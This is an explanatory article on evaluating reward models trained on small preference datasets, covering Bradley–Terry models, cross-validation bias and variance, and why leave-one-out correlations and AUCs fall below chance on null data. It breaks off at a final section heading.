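# Cross-Validating Reward Models Trained on Small Preference Datasets

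## Reward models, small samples and cross-validation

A reward model is a statistical model of human judgement. Developers fit it to people's ratings or choices, and it then gives any new output a score meant to reflect how much people would like it. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. The language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers use a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply or judge every reply in a long training run. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, calls it a proxy objective. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses for image generators: ranking candidates, picking the best of several outputs, filtering data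 and automatic evaluation.

All of this depends on the scores matching the judgements people would make. A developer with plenty of data can check this by setting some judgements aside as a test set. With only 30 or 50 judgements, there are few to spare, so developers usually use cross-validation instead, which uses each judgement for both training and testing, but never for both in the same round.

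### Ratings and preference pairs

A reward model can learn from ratings or from preference pairs. A rating scores a single output, for instance from 1 to 5. A preference pair records which of two outputs for the same prompt a person preferred. Most developers train on pairs, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. Some ask raters how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but keep only its direction. Ratings can be turned into pairs by matching the best-rated output for a prompt with a worse-rated one. Pairs can't be turned into ratings, because a person who prefers one output to another may think both are good or both are bad. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that the field's focus on pairs may be ignoring some benefits of continuous scores.

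For ratings, the analyst uses ordinary regression, describing each output by features, such as its length or the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it internally, and predicting the rating as a constant plus a weighted sum of those features. Pairwise comparisons also require a rule that relates the outputs' scores to the choice between them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

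P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and the scores have no natural zero.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one derivation of this curve. Suppose that each reply has a fixed true value, and that an annotator perceives this value plus a personal error and picks whichever reply looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, which has a very similar curve.

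Each team in a sports league can have its own score because it plays often. The same is true of each language model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models there that shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reply in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Separate scores for existing replies also would not help to score a new one.

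Springall proposed the way out in 1973, which is to compute the score from features. If r is a weighted sum of the features x, with weights w, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (x(A) − x(B))).

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as its inputs. It has no intercept, since swapping A and B must turn a probability p into 1 − p. Any feature the two replies share, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out. Fitting finds the weights w that minimise the sum of −log σ(w · d) over all pairs, where d is the features of the preferred reply minus those of the rejected one. Large reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network and keep the same loss, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward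 differences.

The plain weighted sum is still in use, and it suits small samples because it has few weights to estimate. Kao and colleagues have an AI model score images against written criteria, then fit the criteria's weights to 256 human preference pairs. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to reward text, with 89 criteria based on the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, but its weights come from rankings by AI models rather than people.

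### Where small datasets come from

Human judgements are expensive, especially good ones. Lambert puts a smallish contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. A team entering a new domain can't simply reuse old comparisons, since preference data work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Cheap raters aren't always good enough, either. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* points out that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that raters with the expertise to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire.

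The sample shrinks much further when each person gets their own reward model. For real users of Chatbot Arena, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 labelled pairs for each person in the training set and 12 for each newcomer. Volunteers in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, saw 30 prompts with two replies each. Larger samples are possible. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas for *TIGER* (2026), which fits a separate reward model to each researcher's taste in research ideas.

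Sometimes a single judgement requires a physical trial. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) asked eight people to walk on a treadmill in a motorised hip brace. For each comparison, a participant walked 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another pattern, then named the better one. The algorithm had to estimate the weights of six features from 12 such comparisons, a number chosen partly to avoid fatigue. According to *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a large preference dataset is practically infeasible in rehabilitation, where the wearers are patients.

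Published experiments can make this situation look easier than it is. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used data from 40 annotators who had each labelled about 3,750 pairs of summaries. To imitate limited feedback, it cut the training data to 100 or 150 pairs per person, or 50 for newcomers, but kept the test sets at full size. Somebody who really has only 50 pairs doesn't have a large test set like that. Two invented datasets illustrate this problem.

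**Example A.** One person has rated 30 chatbot replies, each to a different prompt, on a scale from 1 to 10. Five features describe each reply: its length, its average sentence length, and how many list items, hedging phrases and concrete examples it contains. The reward model is a linear regression with five weights and a constant to estimate.

**Example B.** Another person has compared 20 pairs of replies, each pair answering a different prompt. The only feature is whether a reply contains a worked example, and exactly one reply in each pair does. The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model with a single weight. A positive weight favours the reply with the worked example, a negative weight favours the other, and a weight of zero gives a tie.

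### Training fit, held-out fit and cross-validation

An analyst could fit the regression of example A and compare its predictions with the same 30 ratings. This measures the training fit, which nearly always overstates how well the regression predicts new ratings, because regression picks the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to these particular ratings, including their random variation. The effect is large in small samples. When n ratings are unrelated to p features, a regression with a constant still explains, on average, p/(n − 1) of their variance, which is 26% for ten features and 40 ratings. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces this concern back to Larson in 1931. Efron later named the gap between training fit and fit on new data "optimism".

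The simple remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. With a small dataset, this leaves the model less to learn from and makes the test set tiny. In a test set of ten preference pairs, each pair changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes an experiment in which Hawkins and colleagues repeatedly fitted regressions to 100 chemical compounds and compared each estimate of R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) with the true value. When the estimates came from a separate test set, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.18 with 50 test compounds, 0.31 with 20 and 0.50 with 10. With leave-one-out cross-validation, which needed no separate test set, the standard deviation was 0.15.

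K-fold cross-validation works as follows, here with K = 5 on example A:

1. Shuffle the 30 replies and divide them into five parts, or folds, of six.
2. Set the first fold aside, fit the regression to the other 24 replies, and predict the six ratings in the first fold.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting the fit from scratch every time.
4. Compare the 30 predictions with the 30 ratings. No prediction comes from a model that used the rating it predicts.

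Cross-validation has to repeat every step that learns from the data from scratch within each training set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate this with features that are pure noise. Choosing the most promising features on the whole dataset before cross-validating gave an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% when they were chosen anew within each training set.

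Leave-one-out is the case K = n, where each fold holds a single observation. Example A then takes 30 regressions, each on 29 replies, and example B takes 20 fits, each on 19 pairs. There is only one such split, so repeating the procedure gives the same answer, whereas reshuffling the data and drawing five new folds generally gives a different one. The extra fits take very little time for a small regression but may be impractical for a large neural network.

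The reward model that goes into use is normally a new one fitted to all of the data, rather than one of the models fitted during cross-validation. Cross-validation therefore never tests it directly.

### Measures of fit

Five measures recur in work on reward models.

| Measure | Data | Definition | Value without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | ratings | average of (rating − prediction)² | variance of the ratings |
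| Cross-validated R² | ratings | 1 − (squared error of the held-out predictions ÷ squared error of predicting a mean) | 0 |
| Correlation | ratings | covariance of ratings and predictions ÷ product of their standard deviations | 0 |
| AUC | outputs labelled good or bad | share of all good–bad combinations in which the good output has the higher score, ties counting half | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | preference pairs | share of pairs in which the preferred output has the higher score | 50% |

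The last column gives the value that guessing, or always predicting the mean, would reach on a large new sample. R² is negative when the predictions have a larger total squared error than always predicting the mean. Raschka follows Hawkins and colleagues in calling the leave-one-out version of R² "q²". AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".

Mean squared error and pairwise accuracy are averages over single observations. Each rating has its own squared error, and the model ranks each pair correctly or incorrectly. A pair contains two outputs but counts as one observation, and the same fitted model scores both. Correlation and AUC compare observations with one another, so they can't be computed from a single observation. R² is a mixed case because it divides an ordinary sum of squared errors by a term that grows with the spread of the ratings, then subtracts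 the result from 1. The same errors therefore give a lower R² for a person who rates everything 6 or 7 than for one who uses the whole scale.

The measures can disagree badly. Predictions of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for ratings of 3, 6 and 9 have a perfect correlation but a large squared error. Xu and colleagues give an example with preference pairs, in which a reward model scores the two replies to one prompt at 101 and 100, and the two replies to another prompt at 1 and 0. The preferred reply scores higher both times, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. The AUC is only 0.75, because it also compares preferred and rejected replies across prompts, and the preferred reply with a score of 1 ranks below the rejected reply with a score of 100. The model ranks the replies to each prompt correctly, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the level of the scores from one prompt to the next.

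Cross-validation complicates scoring because the held-out predictions come from different models. This does not affect an average over single observations, since each prediction is compared only with its own label. The analyst can compute a correlation or an AUC within each fold and average the results, or compute it once over the held-out predictions from all folds, which gives a pooled score. Leave-one-out allows only a pooled correlation, because a correlation cannot be computed on a single reply. The leave-one-out correlation for example A therefore compares 30 predictions from 30 different regressions.

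### Bias and variance of an estimate

Whatever the measure, a cross-validated score is an estimate, and it can be wrong because of bias or variance. If the person in example A rated many fresh sets of 30 replies, and the analyst cross-validated a reward model on each set, the scores would differ. The bias is the average of those scores minus the target, the quantity that the score is supposed to estimate. The variance is the mean squared deviation of the scores from their own average. Averaging over repeated studies does not remove bias, whereas a procedure with high variance can be right on average and still be far off in a single study.

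Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing the bias and variance of an estimate with those of the fitted model. A flexible reward model may have high variance, changing a great deal from one training set to the next, while a very large test set still gives a precise estimate of its average error. Their example of a biased estimate comes from training a model on half the data and testing it on the other half. Its error tends to be larger than that of the final model, which is trained on all the data. The estimate is therefore pessimistic, which means a positive bias when it measures error and a negative bias when it measures accuracy.

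Variance is harder to estimate from a single dataset. Reshuffling the folds of example A and repeating the cross-validation shows how much the score depends on how the data were split. Every repeat uses the same 30 replies, so reshuffling cannot show how much the score would change with a different 30.

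## What a cross-validated score estimates

Suppose the leave-one-out R² for example A is −0.1. An analyst might conclude that the person's ratings are unrelated to the five features, that no reward model could predict the ratings from those features, that this particular regression is bad, or that regressions on about 30 ratings tend to be bad. These conclusions are about four different quantities, and a cross-validated score estimates only one of them well.

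### Four quantities

Example B is simple enough that we can work out all four. Suppose the person prefers the reply with a worked example 60% of the time, whatever the prompt.

| Quantity | Value in example B |
|---|---|
| Strength of the association in the population | a 60:40 preference, or a Bradley–Terry weight of about 0.41 |
| Accuracy of the best possible model | 60% |
| Accuracy of the model just fitted | 60% or 40%, or 50% if the sample is evenly split |
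| Average accuracy of models fitted to 20 pairs | 56.3% |

The model has one weight, so its accuracy depends only on the sign of that weight. In 75.5% of samples of 20 pairs, most choices favour worked examples, so the weight is positive and the model ranks 60% of new pairs correctly. In 12.8% of samples, most choices happen to go against worked examples, and the model ranks only 40% of new pairs correctly. The other 11.7% of samples split ten to ten, which gives a weight of zero and a tie on every new pair (counted here as half right). The average accuracy over all samples is 56.3%, although no single model has that accuracy.

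The association and the best possible accuracy are easy to confuse because they often have the same value. When ratings are a weighted sum of the features plus noise, the share of variance that the features explain in the population equals the R² of the best possible model. The two differ when the relation is not linear. If the person in example A likes replies of medium length and dislikes both short and long ones, length may have no correlation with the ratings, while a model that allows for a curve predicts them well.

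Neither of these two depends on sample size, but the average accuracy of fitted models does. With 200 pairs instead of 20, more than 99% of samples have a majority in the right direction, and the average accuracy is very close to 60%.

Suppose that in example B, by bad luck, 12 of the 20 choices went against worked examples. Whichever pair the analyst leaves out, most of the other 19 still go against worked examples, so all 20 held-out predictions do too, and 12 are right. The leave-one-out score is 60%, but the fitted model will predict only 40% of new pairs correctly. If 12 of the 20 choices had favoured worked examples, the score would also have been 60%, and so would the model's accuracy on new pairs. The score depends on the size of the majority in the sample, not on whether it matches the majority among new pairs.

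Averaged over all possible samples, though, the leave-one-out accuracy is 56.3%, the same as the average accuracy of the fitted models. Lei gives the general result that, if the observations are independent draws from one population, the expected cross-validated error equals the expected error of a model fitted to a random sample the size of the training set. This holds for any fitting method, provided the score is an average over single observations. For AUC, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines a similar target, which holds the numbers of good and bad outputs fixed and compares only outputs scored by the same fitted model. A pooled AUC doesn't meet the second condition, because it compares outputs scored by different fitted models.

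### The theorem of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani

A score can be right on average and still be a poor guide to the particular model at hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove that this happens with ordinary regression. Their theorem has these premises:

- The ratings are a weighted sum of the features plus noise.
- The noise is Gaussian, has the same variance for every observation and is independent of the features.
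- The analyst fits the weights by least squares and measures squared error.

Under these assumptions, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, conditional on the sample's features. Among samples with the same features, a low cross-validated error therefore does not indicate that a sample produced a better model than usual.

The true error of the fitted model depends only on how far its weights are from the true ones. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the ratings and the fitted values, because adding any weighted sum of the features to the ratings shifts each held-out prediction by the same amount as its rating and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the fitted weights and the residuals are independent, a standard result of regression theory, so the true error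 and the cross-validated error are independent too.

Bates and colleagues also state the theorem another way. Suppose the person in example A rated the same 30 replies twice, with fresh random variation the second time, and the analyst fitted one regression to each set of ratings. The cross-validated error from the second set would estimate the first regression's true error exactly as well as the cross-validated error from the first set would.

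The score can miss large differences between fitted models. In example A with normally distributed features, error in the five weights adds 0.22σ² to the squared error on average, where σ² is the noise variance. It adds less than 0.05σ² in about one sample in twenty, and more than 0.5σ² in about as many.

To show that cross-validation estimates the average error instead, Bates and colleagues also need to assume that the features are normally distributed and that their number grows in proportion to the sample size. The correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's true error then goes to zero, and the cross-validated error estimates the average error with a smaller mean squared error than it does the fitted model's own error. The result covers K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation, as well as a single split into training and test data followed by a refit on all the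 data, so replacing cross-validation with a single split doesn't help.

The theorem is about least squares and does not automatically extend to Bradley–Terry models or to regressions that shrink their weights, but Example B shows the same problem even more plainly. The average is the right target anyway for a researcher comparing two ways of training reward models, but a developer about to deploy a particular model wants to know that model's accuracy instead, and measuring it requires fresh judgements.

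### When the fitted model is close to the average

The distinction between the fitted model's error and the average error across training samples stops mattering when different samples produce nearly the same model. Bates and colleagues note that if the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows, the gap between the two eventually becomes negligible compared with the random error of the score.

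Statisticians call the general condition stability, meaning that changing one training observation makes little difference to the fitted model. In one version, Lei measures how much the model's true error changes when a fresh draw replaces a single training observation. If n times the typical change is negligible compared with the standard deviation of the error across test observations, then the fitted model's error and the average error are interchangeable in large samples. This condition is easier to meet than it looks. A fitting method that minimises error ends up near a minimum, where a small change in the weights hardly affects the true error, even if it noticeably changes individual predictions. For instance, when the model just predicts the mean of the training ratings, replacing one rating changes the loss on a given test rating by an amount of order 1/n, but changes the true error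 by only order 1/n^1.5.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, use a weaker kind of stability and a slightly different target, the average true error of the K models fitted during cross-validation. Their stability condition takes the change in loss on a test observation when one training observation is replaced, and subtracts the change in the model's average loss. The mean square of this difference must shrink faster than 1/n in the usual case. Nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and some forms of stochastic gradient descent can satisfy this condition. But none of the K models is normally used after cross-validation, so their average error is mainly useful as a proxy for another quantity. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (2020) covers both this target and the average error over all possible samples.

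All of these are results about large samples. For leave-one-out, Lei also proves a bound that applies at any size:

expected squared gap between the score and the fitted model's true error ≤ B²/n + 6Bε

Here B is a bound on the loss and ε is the average absolute change in loss on a new observation when one training observation is removed. In example B, B is 1. Removing a pair changes the model's prediction only when the sample is tied, which makes ε about 0.06. The bound is therefore 0.40, which allows a typical gap of 63 percentage points, too large to be useful for an accuracy score. The true gap is smaller, but at 20 pairs stability theory does not ensure that the score describes the model just fitted. Bates and colleagues also warn that stability may fail in small samples or with many features.

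### How a real effect can give a negative score

The average error of fitted models includes the error from estimating their weights, and in a small sample this can exceed the reduction in error from using the features. For least squares, we can calculate exactly when that happens.

Suppose that the linear model holds, that the p features are normally distributed, and that the training set has m observations. The expected squared error on a new observation has three parts:

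1. The noise in the new rating contributes σ². Even a model with the true weights would have this error.
2. Error in the constant contributes σ²/m.
3. Error in the p weights contributes σ² × (m + 1)/m × p/(m − p − 2).

The factor p/(m − p − 2) comes from averaging over all the sets of features that the training sample could have had. Some of those sets pin down the weights poorly, and they raise the average. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) derives the corresponding result for a regression without a constant, where the denominator is m − p − 1. Adding the three parts gives

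expected squared error = σ² (m + 1)(m − 2) / (m (m − p − 2)),

provided that m is greater than p + 2. For leave-one-out on example A, m = 29 and p = 5, so the parts are σ², 0.03σ² and 0.24σ², and the total is 1.27σ².

The natural competitor is a model that ignores the features and predicts the mean of the training ratings. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define R² as a comparison with this model, namely one minus the ratio of the two expected errors. The training mean has an expected squared error of (m + 1)/m times the variance of the ratings, slightly more than the variance itself, because the mean is also an estimate. If the features explain a share ρ² of the variance in the population, then σ² is 1 − ρ² times the variance, the factor (m + 1)/m cancels, and

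expected R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²)(m − 2)/(m − p − 2).

This is positive only if ρ² is greater than p/(m − 2). In example A the threshold is 5/27, or 18.5%. If the five features explain less than that share of the variance in this person's ratings, the regression will on average predict new ratings worse than the mean does. If the features explain nothing, the expected R² is −0.23, or −0.27 when measured against the true population mean, which nobody knows in practice.

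The table repeats the calculation for a single feature and for 200 ratings, always with leave-one-out.

| Ratings | Features | Share of variance needed to beat the mean | Expected R² if features explain nothing | Expected R² if they explain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 18.5% | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 1 | 3.7% | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | −0.01 | 0.10 |

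An association that explains 10% of the variance therefore doesn't improve the predictions of the five-feature regression on 30 ratings, and may worsen them, but it does improve prediction in the other three cases. Using fewer features helps only if the remaining feature carries the signal. If five uncorrelated features explain 2% each, keeping one of them leaves 2%, which is still below the 3.7% needed.

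The threshold also depends on the choice of mean. Some analysts divide by the squared deviations from the mean of all 30 ratings. That mean has an advantage because it includes the rating to be predicted, and using it raises the threshold for example A from 18.5% to about 24%.

### Skewed features and a real case

The features in example A are unlikely to be normally distributed. Most replies probably contain no list items, and a few contain many. Those few have high leverage, meaning that their ratings pull the fitted regression strongly towards them. When the analyst leaves one out and predicts its rating, the regression lacks most of the information about how list items affect ratings.

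*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the expected leave-one-out R² that accounts for leverage. The formula treats the features as fixed and uses the mean of all ratings as the reference. In example A, it gives a threshold of 22.7% if leverage is perfectly even. In Tipton's illustrations with 100 observations and ten features, skew reduced the design's efficiency by about a quarter on average. An equal loss in example A would raise the threshold to 27.5%. *Thoughts on prediction and cross-validation* (Christensen, 2015) gives a more extreme case. For a cubic curve fitted to seven points, with three near each end of the range and one alone in the middle, the expected leave-one-out error is more than five times the noise variance.

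Tipton also reanalyses a study that tried to predict how sociable people are from their smartphone use. With 620 participants and 100 features, least squares had a leave-one-out R² of −0.171. Yet the features did contain information about sociability, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 20% for the share of variance they explain in the population. They would have had to explain 36.1% for this regression to predict better than the mean. The formula for normally distributed features would give a threshold of only 16.2%, but these features were severely skewed.

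Prediction worked when the model was fitted instead with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so shrinks them towards zero. For this method to work, the features had to explain only about 2.5% of the variance. Its leave-one-out R² on the same participants and the same 100 features was 0.079.

### Reading a negative score

A negative R² is weak evidence against an association. In example A, the expected score is negative whenever the features explain less than 18.5% of the variance. It is −0.23 with no association and −0.10 when the features explain 10% of the variance, so an observed score of −0.15 would hardly help to distinguish the two cases. That score would count against a strong association, since the expected R² is 0.39 when the features explain half the variance. To find out whether there is any association, the analyst needs a test designed for that question.

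The score is evidence of whether this fitting method, with this many features and ratings, is likely to predict better than the mean. If it isn't, nobody should use the resulting model to predict ratings, even if the association is real. A negative score for least squares doesn't show that ridge regression, or least squares with more data, would also fail. Tipton compares expected R² to statistical power, which likewise depends on both the design of a study and the size of the effect. Even when a design exactly meets the threshold, the fitted model beats the mean in only about half of samples.

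A negative R² also doesn't show that the model ranks outputs badly. In the smartphone study, the least-squares predictions were less accurate than the mean but still had a correlation of 0.24 with the held-out values. They put people in a sensible order but spread them over far too wide a scale. In example A with even leverage, Tipton's formulas imply a correlation of about 0.3 when expected R² is zero. Picking the best of several replies requires only their order, so a developer who rejects a reward model over a negative R² may be rejecting it for a fault that doesn't affect its intended use.

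### The cost of smaller training sets

A cross-validated score is pessimistic even as an estimate of average error, because each model is trained on only part of the sample. The error formula gives the size of this bias in example A. In the last column, the five features explain 20% of the variance.

| Method | Training ratings | Expected squared error | Excess over the final model | Expected R² |
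|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 30 | 1.26σ² | – | 0.03 |
| Leave-one-out | 29 | 1.27σ² | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 10-fold | 27 | 1.30σ² | 3.0% | 0.00 |
| 5-fold | 24 | 1.35σ² | 7.2% | −0.04 |
| 2-fold | 15 | 1.73σ² | 38% | −0.30 |

The threshold for beating the mean is 5/22 (22.7%) with 5-fold cross-validation and 5/28 (17.9%) for the final model. If the features explain 20%, the final model is slightly better than the mean on average. Leave-one-out gives a slightly positive expected score, but 5-fold gives a negative one, so an analyst who ran 5-fold might discard the model.

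Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, quotes a general approximation by Burman. With a fixed number of features and a large sample, the bias is roughly a constant divided by n(K − 1). By that rule, the bias of 5-fold on 30 observations should be 29/4, or 7.25, times that of leave-one-out. The exact ratio in the table is about 7.8. The rule also implies that the bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With 200 ratings and five features, the excess for 5-fold falls to 0.8%, about the same as for leave-one-out with 30 ratings.

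Bates and colleagues add that, with a fixed number of folds, the bias doesn't always vanish as the sample grows. If the number of features grows too, the bias settles at a constant, and methods that select a few important features can behave quite differently on a slightly smaller training set. They suggest using more folds in such cases. In example B, by contrast, losing a pair doesn't change the average accuracy. Nineteen pairs can never tie, and their majority points the right way exactly as often as that of 20 pairs when ties count half, so the average accuracy is 56.3% at both sizes.

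For regressions with six coefficients fitted to 30 ratings with normal features, the average error is about 1.26σ², where σ² is the error of the best possible model. Leave-one-out is within 1% of that figure on average. Some descriptions make it sound far more biased because they compare it with σ², although nobody with 30 ratings has the best possible model. Christensen, for example, correctly points out that for a regression of this size, the leave-one-out error is at least 1.25σ² while the training error is on average 0.8σ², so leave-one-out overshoots σ² by more than the training error undershoots it. On bias alone, leave-one-out is the better choice for small samples.

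## Why scores fall below chance when there is nothing to find

Leave-one-out gives almost unbiased estimates of squared error, but its estimates of correlation and AUC can be heavily biased. On a null dataset, where the features carry no information about the judgements, these two scores average well below chance. An analyst who gets a correlation of −0.4 may start looking for reversed labels or a bug in the code even though the labels and code are correct.

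### A model that predicts only the mean

The simplest reward model for example A ignores the features and predicts the mean of its training ratings. If ȳ is the mean of all n ratings, the mean of those left after removing rating yᵢ is

mᵢ = (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1) = ȳ − (yᵢ − ȳ)/(n − 1).

Suppose the mean ȳ of 30 ratings is 6. Without a reply rated 9, the other 29 ratings average 5.90, and without a reply rated 3, they average 6.10. The prediction falls linearly as the held-out rating rises, so the leave-one-out correlation is exactly −1 for any number of ratings, unless they are all equal. Similarly, leaving out a wet year gives a drier mean, as lecture slides from IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, point out.

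Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, named this negative relation distributional bias. It distorts the score when the analyst pools predictions from different folds. Each prediction comes from a model with a slightly different mean, and a pooled correlation treats those differences as predictions about the replies.

The effect on R² is milder. The held-out error yᵢ − mᵢ equals (yᵢ − ȳ) × n/(n − 1), so with ȳ as the reference,

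leave-one-out R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))².

This is −0.108 for 20 ratings, −0.070 for 30 and −0.020 for 100. About half of the shortfall comes from having to estimate the mean, and the other half from using ȳ as the reference. With the training mean mᵢ as the reference, R² is exactly 0.

More data doesn't help the correlation in the same way, because a correlation doesn't depend on how much the predictions vary. With 1,000 ratings the predictions differ only by thousandths of a point, but the correlation is still −1. Squaring it to get an "R²" would give this useless model a perfect score of 1. *Establishment of best practices for evidence for prediction* (Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux, 2020) recommends computing R² from sums of squares instead.

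### Regressions on random features

Adding features weakens the effect. Suppose 15 of the 30 replies contain a worked example and the regression uses only that feature. The prediction for a held-out reply is then the mean of the other 14 ratings in its group, so the correlation within each group is again −1. A difference between the two group means can offset this, but on a null dataset that difference is due to chance and usually small. If the ratings are normally distributed, the leave-one-out correlation averages about −0.40. It moves toward zero slowly, reaching about −0.3 with 100 ratings and −0.15 with 1,000.

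With five random features and even leverage, the average score for 30 ratings is about −0.13. The larger regression isn't any better. It fits more noise, so its predictions vary more for reasons unrelated to the training mean.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found this problem while trying to predict people's learning rates from brain scans. He shuffled the outcomes as a check and expected correlations around zero, but got strongly negative ones. He then simulated unrelated pairs of variables at several sample sizes in *The perils of leave-one-out crossvalidation for individual difference analyses* (Poldrack, 2012). Leave-one-out was the most biased method, and the bias was still substantial in very large samples. Splitting the data into halves with identical values of the predictor gave the least bias, and using eight folds with similar distributions of both variables gave an intermediate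 amount.

He also reanalysed a published study that had found a correlation of 0.37 between a brain response and later weight gain. He read the data points off the study's scatterplot, cross-validated a regression on them, and repeated the analysis on 500 shuffled versions of the data.

| Method | Correlation, real outcomes | Average correlation, shuffled outcomes | 95th percentile, shuffled outcomes |
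|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.176 | −0.277 | 0.155 |
| 4-fold | 0.184 | −0.148 | 0.161 |
| 4-fold, balanced | 0.194 | −0.066 | 0.213 |
| 4-fold, balanced, no intercept | 0.256 | −0.037 | 0.213 |

The leave-one-out correlation was only 0.176, but that is 0.45 above the average for shuffled outcomes. A permutation test accounts for this below-zero average because it compares the score with scores from shuffled data. Balancing the folds so that they had similar distributions of brain response and weight gain removed most, but not all, of the bias.

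The last row shows a remedy from the discussion under the post, which is to fix the regression's intercept at zero so that it can't change with the training mean. This makes sense for ratings only if the analyst centres them first, since otherwise the predictions would be far too low.

How well it works depends on where the bias comes from. Poldrack originally attributed the bias to the slope, which moves towards zero when an extreme point is left out. A reader attributed it to the shifting mean, and suspected that some bias would remain without an intercept. Both were partly right. In the example with one yes-or-no feature and 30 ratings, dropping the intercept after centring changes the average correlation from about −0.40 to about −0.22. The remaining bias comes from the slope, which also depends on which rating is left out.

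### Outputs labelled good or bad

The same thing happens when people label outputs good or bad, because the mean label is the share of good outputs. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 20 observations, five of them randomly labelled as events. Holding out an event leaves 4 events among the other 19 observations (21%), while holding out a non-event leaves 5 (26%). A model whose predictions stay close to the training share therefore gives held-out events lower probabilities than held-out non-events. In this example, the leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and exactly 0 for ridge regression.

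To show how much information leaks, Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor that returns the negative of the training set's mean label, without using the features. Under leave-one-out, its AUC is 1 on any dataset that contains both labels. Without the minus sign, the AUC is 0. Leaving out more observations at a time weakens the leak only gradually. In simulated datasets of 250 to 300 observations, the dummy's average AUC was still 0.55 when each fold held 100. With four per fold, it was 0.76 when the two labels were equally common and 0.88 when one made up 10%.

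Ordinary models tend to predict values near the training mean, so they resemble the opposite of that dummy predictor. Austin and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to random labels and 20 random features, where an unbiased AUC estimate averages 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across simulations. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and a method that averages the labels of the five nearest observations both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression's predictions stayed much closer to the share of positive labels in the training data, so small shifts in that share had more influence on the ranking.

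Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had described the same problem 18 years earlier. They were interested in predicting cancer outcomes from gene activity, where samples are small and signals weak. Their explanation starts from Bayes' theorem, by which the log-odds that an output with features x is good are

log(f₁(x)/f₂(x)) + log(π₁/π₂).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the features among good and bad outputs, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of good and bad outputs. The first term contains all the information from the features. The second is the same for every output that one model scores, so it can't affect the ranking within a fold, but it varies in the wrong direction across folds as the training share changes. The first term outweighs this variation when the signal is strong, but the second can decide the order when the signal is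 weak. Consistent with this, Austin and colleagues found that the bias grew as they added noise to simulations with a real signal.

Replacing leave-one-out with 10-fold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Parker and colleagues got pooled AUCs below 0.3 on random data with 10-fold cross-validation.

### Keeping the training mean constant

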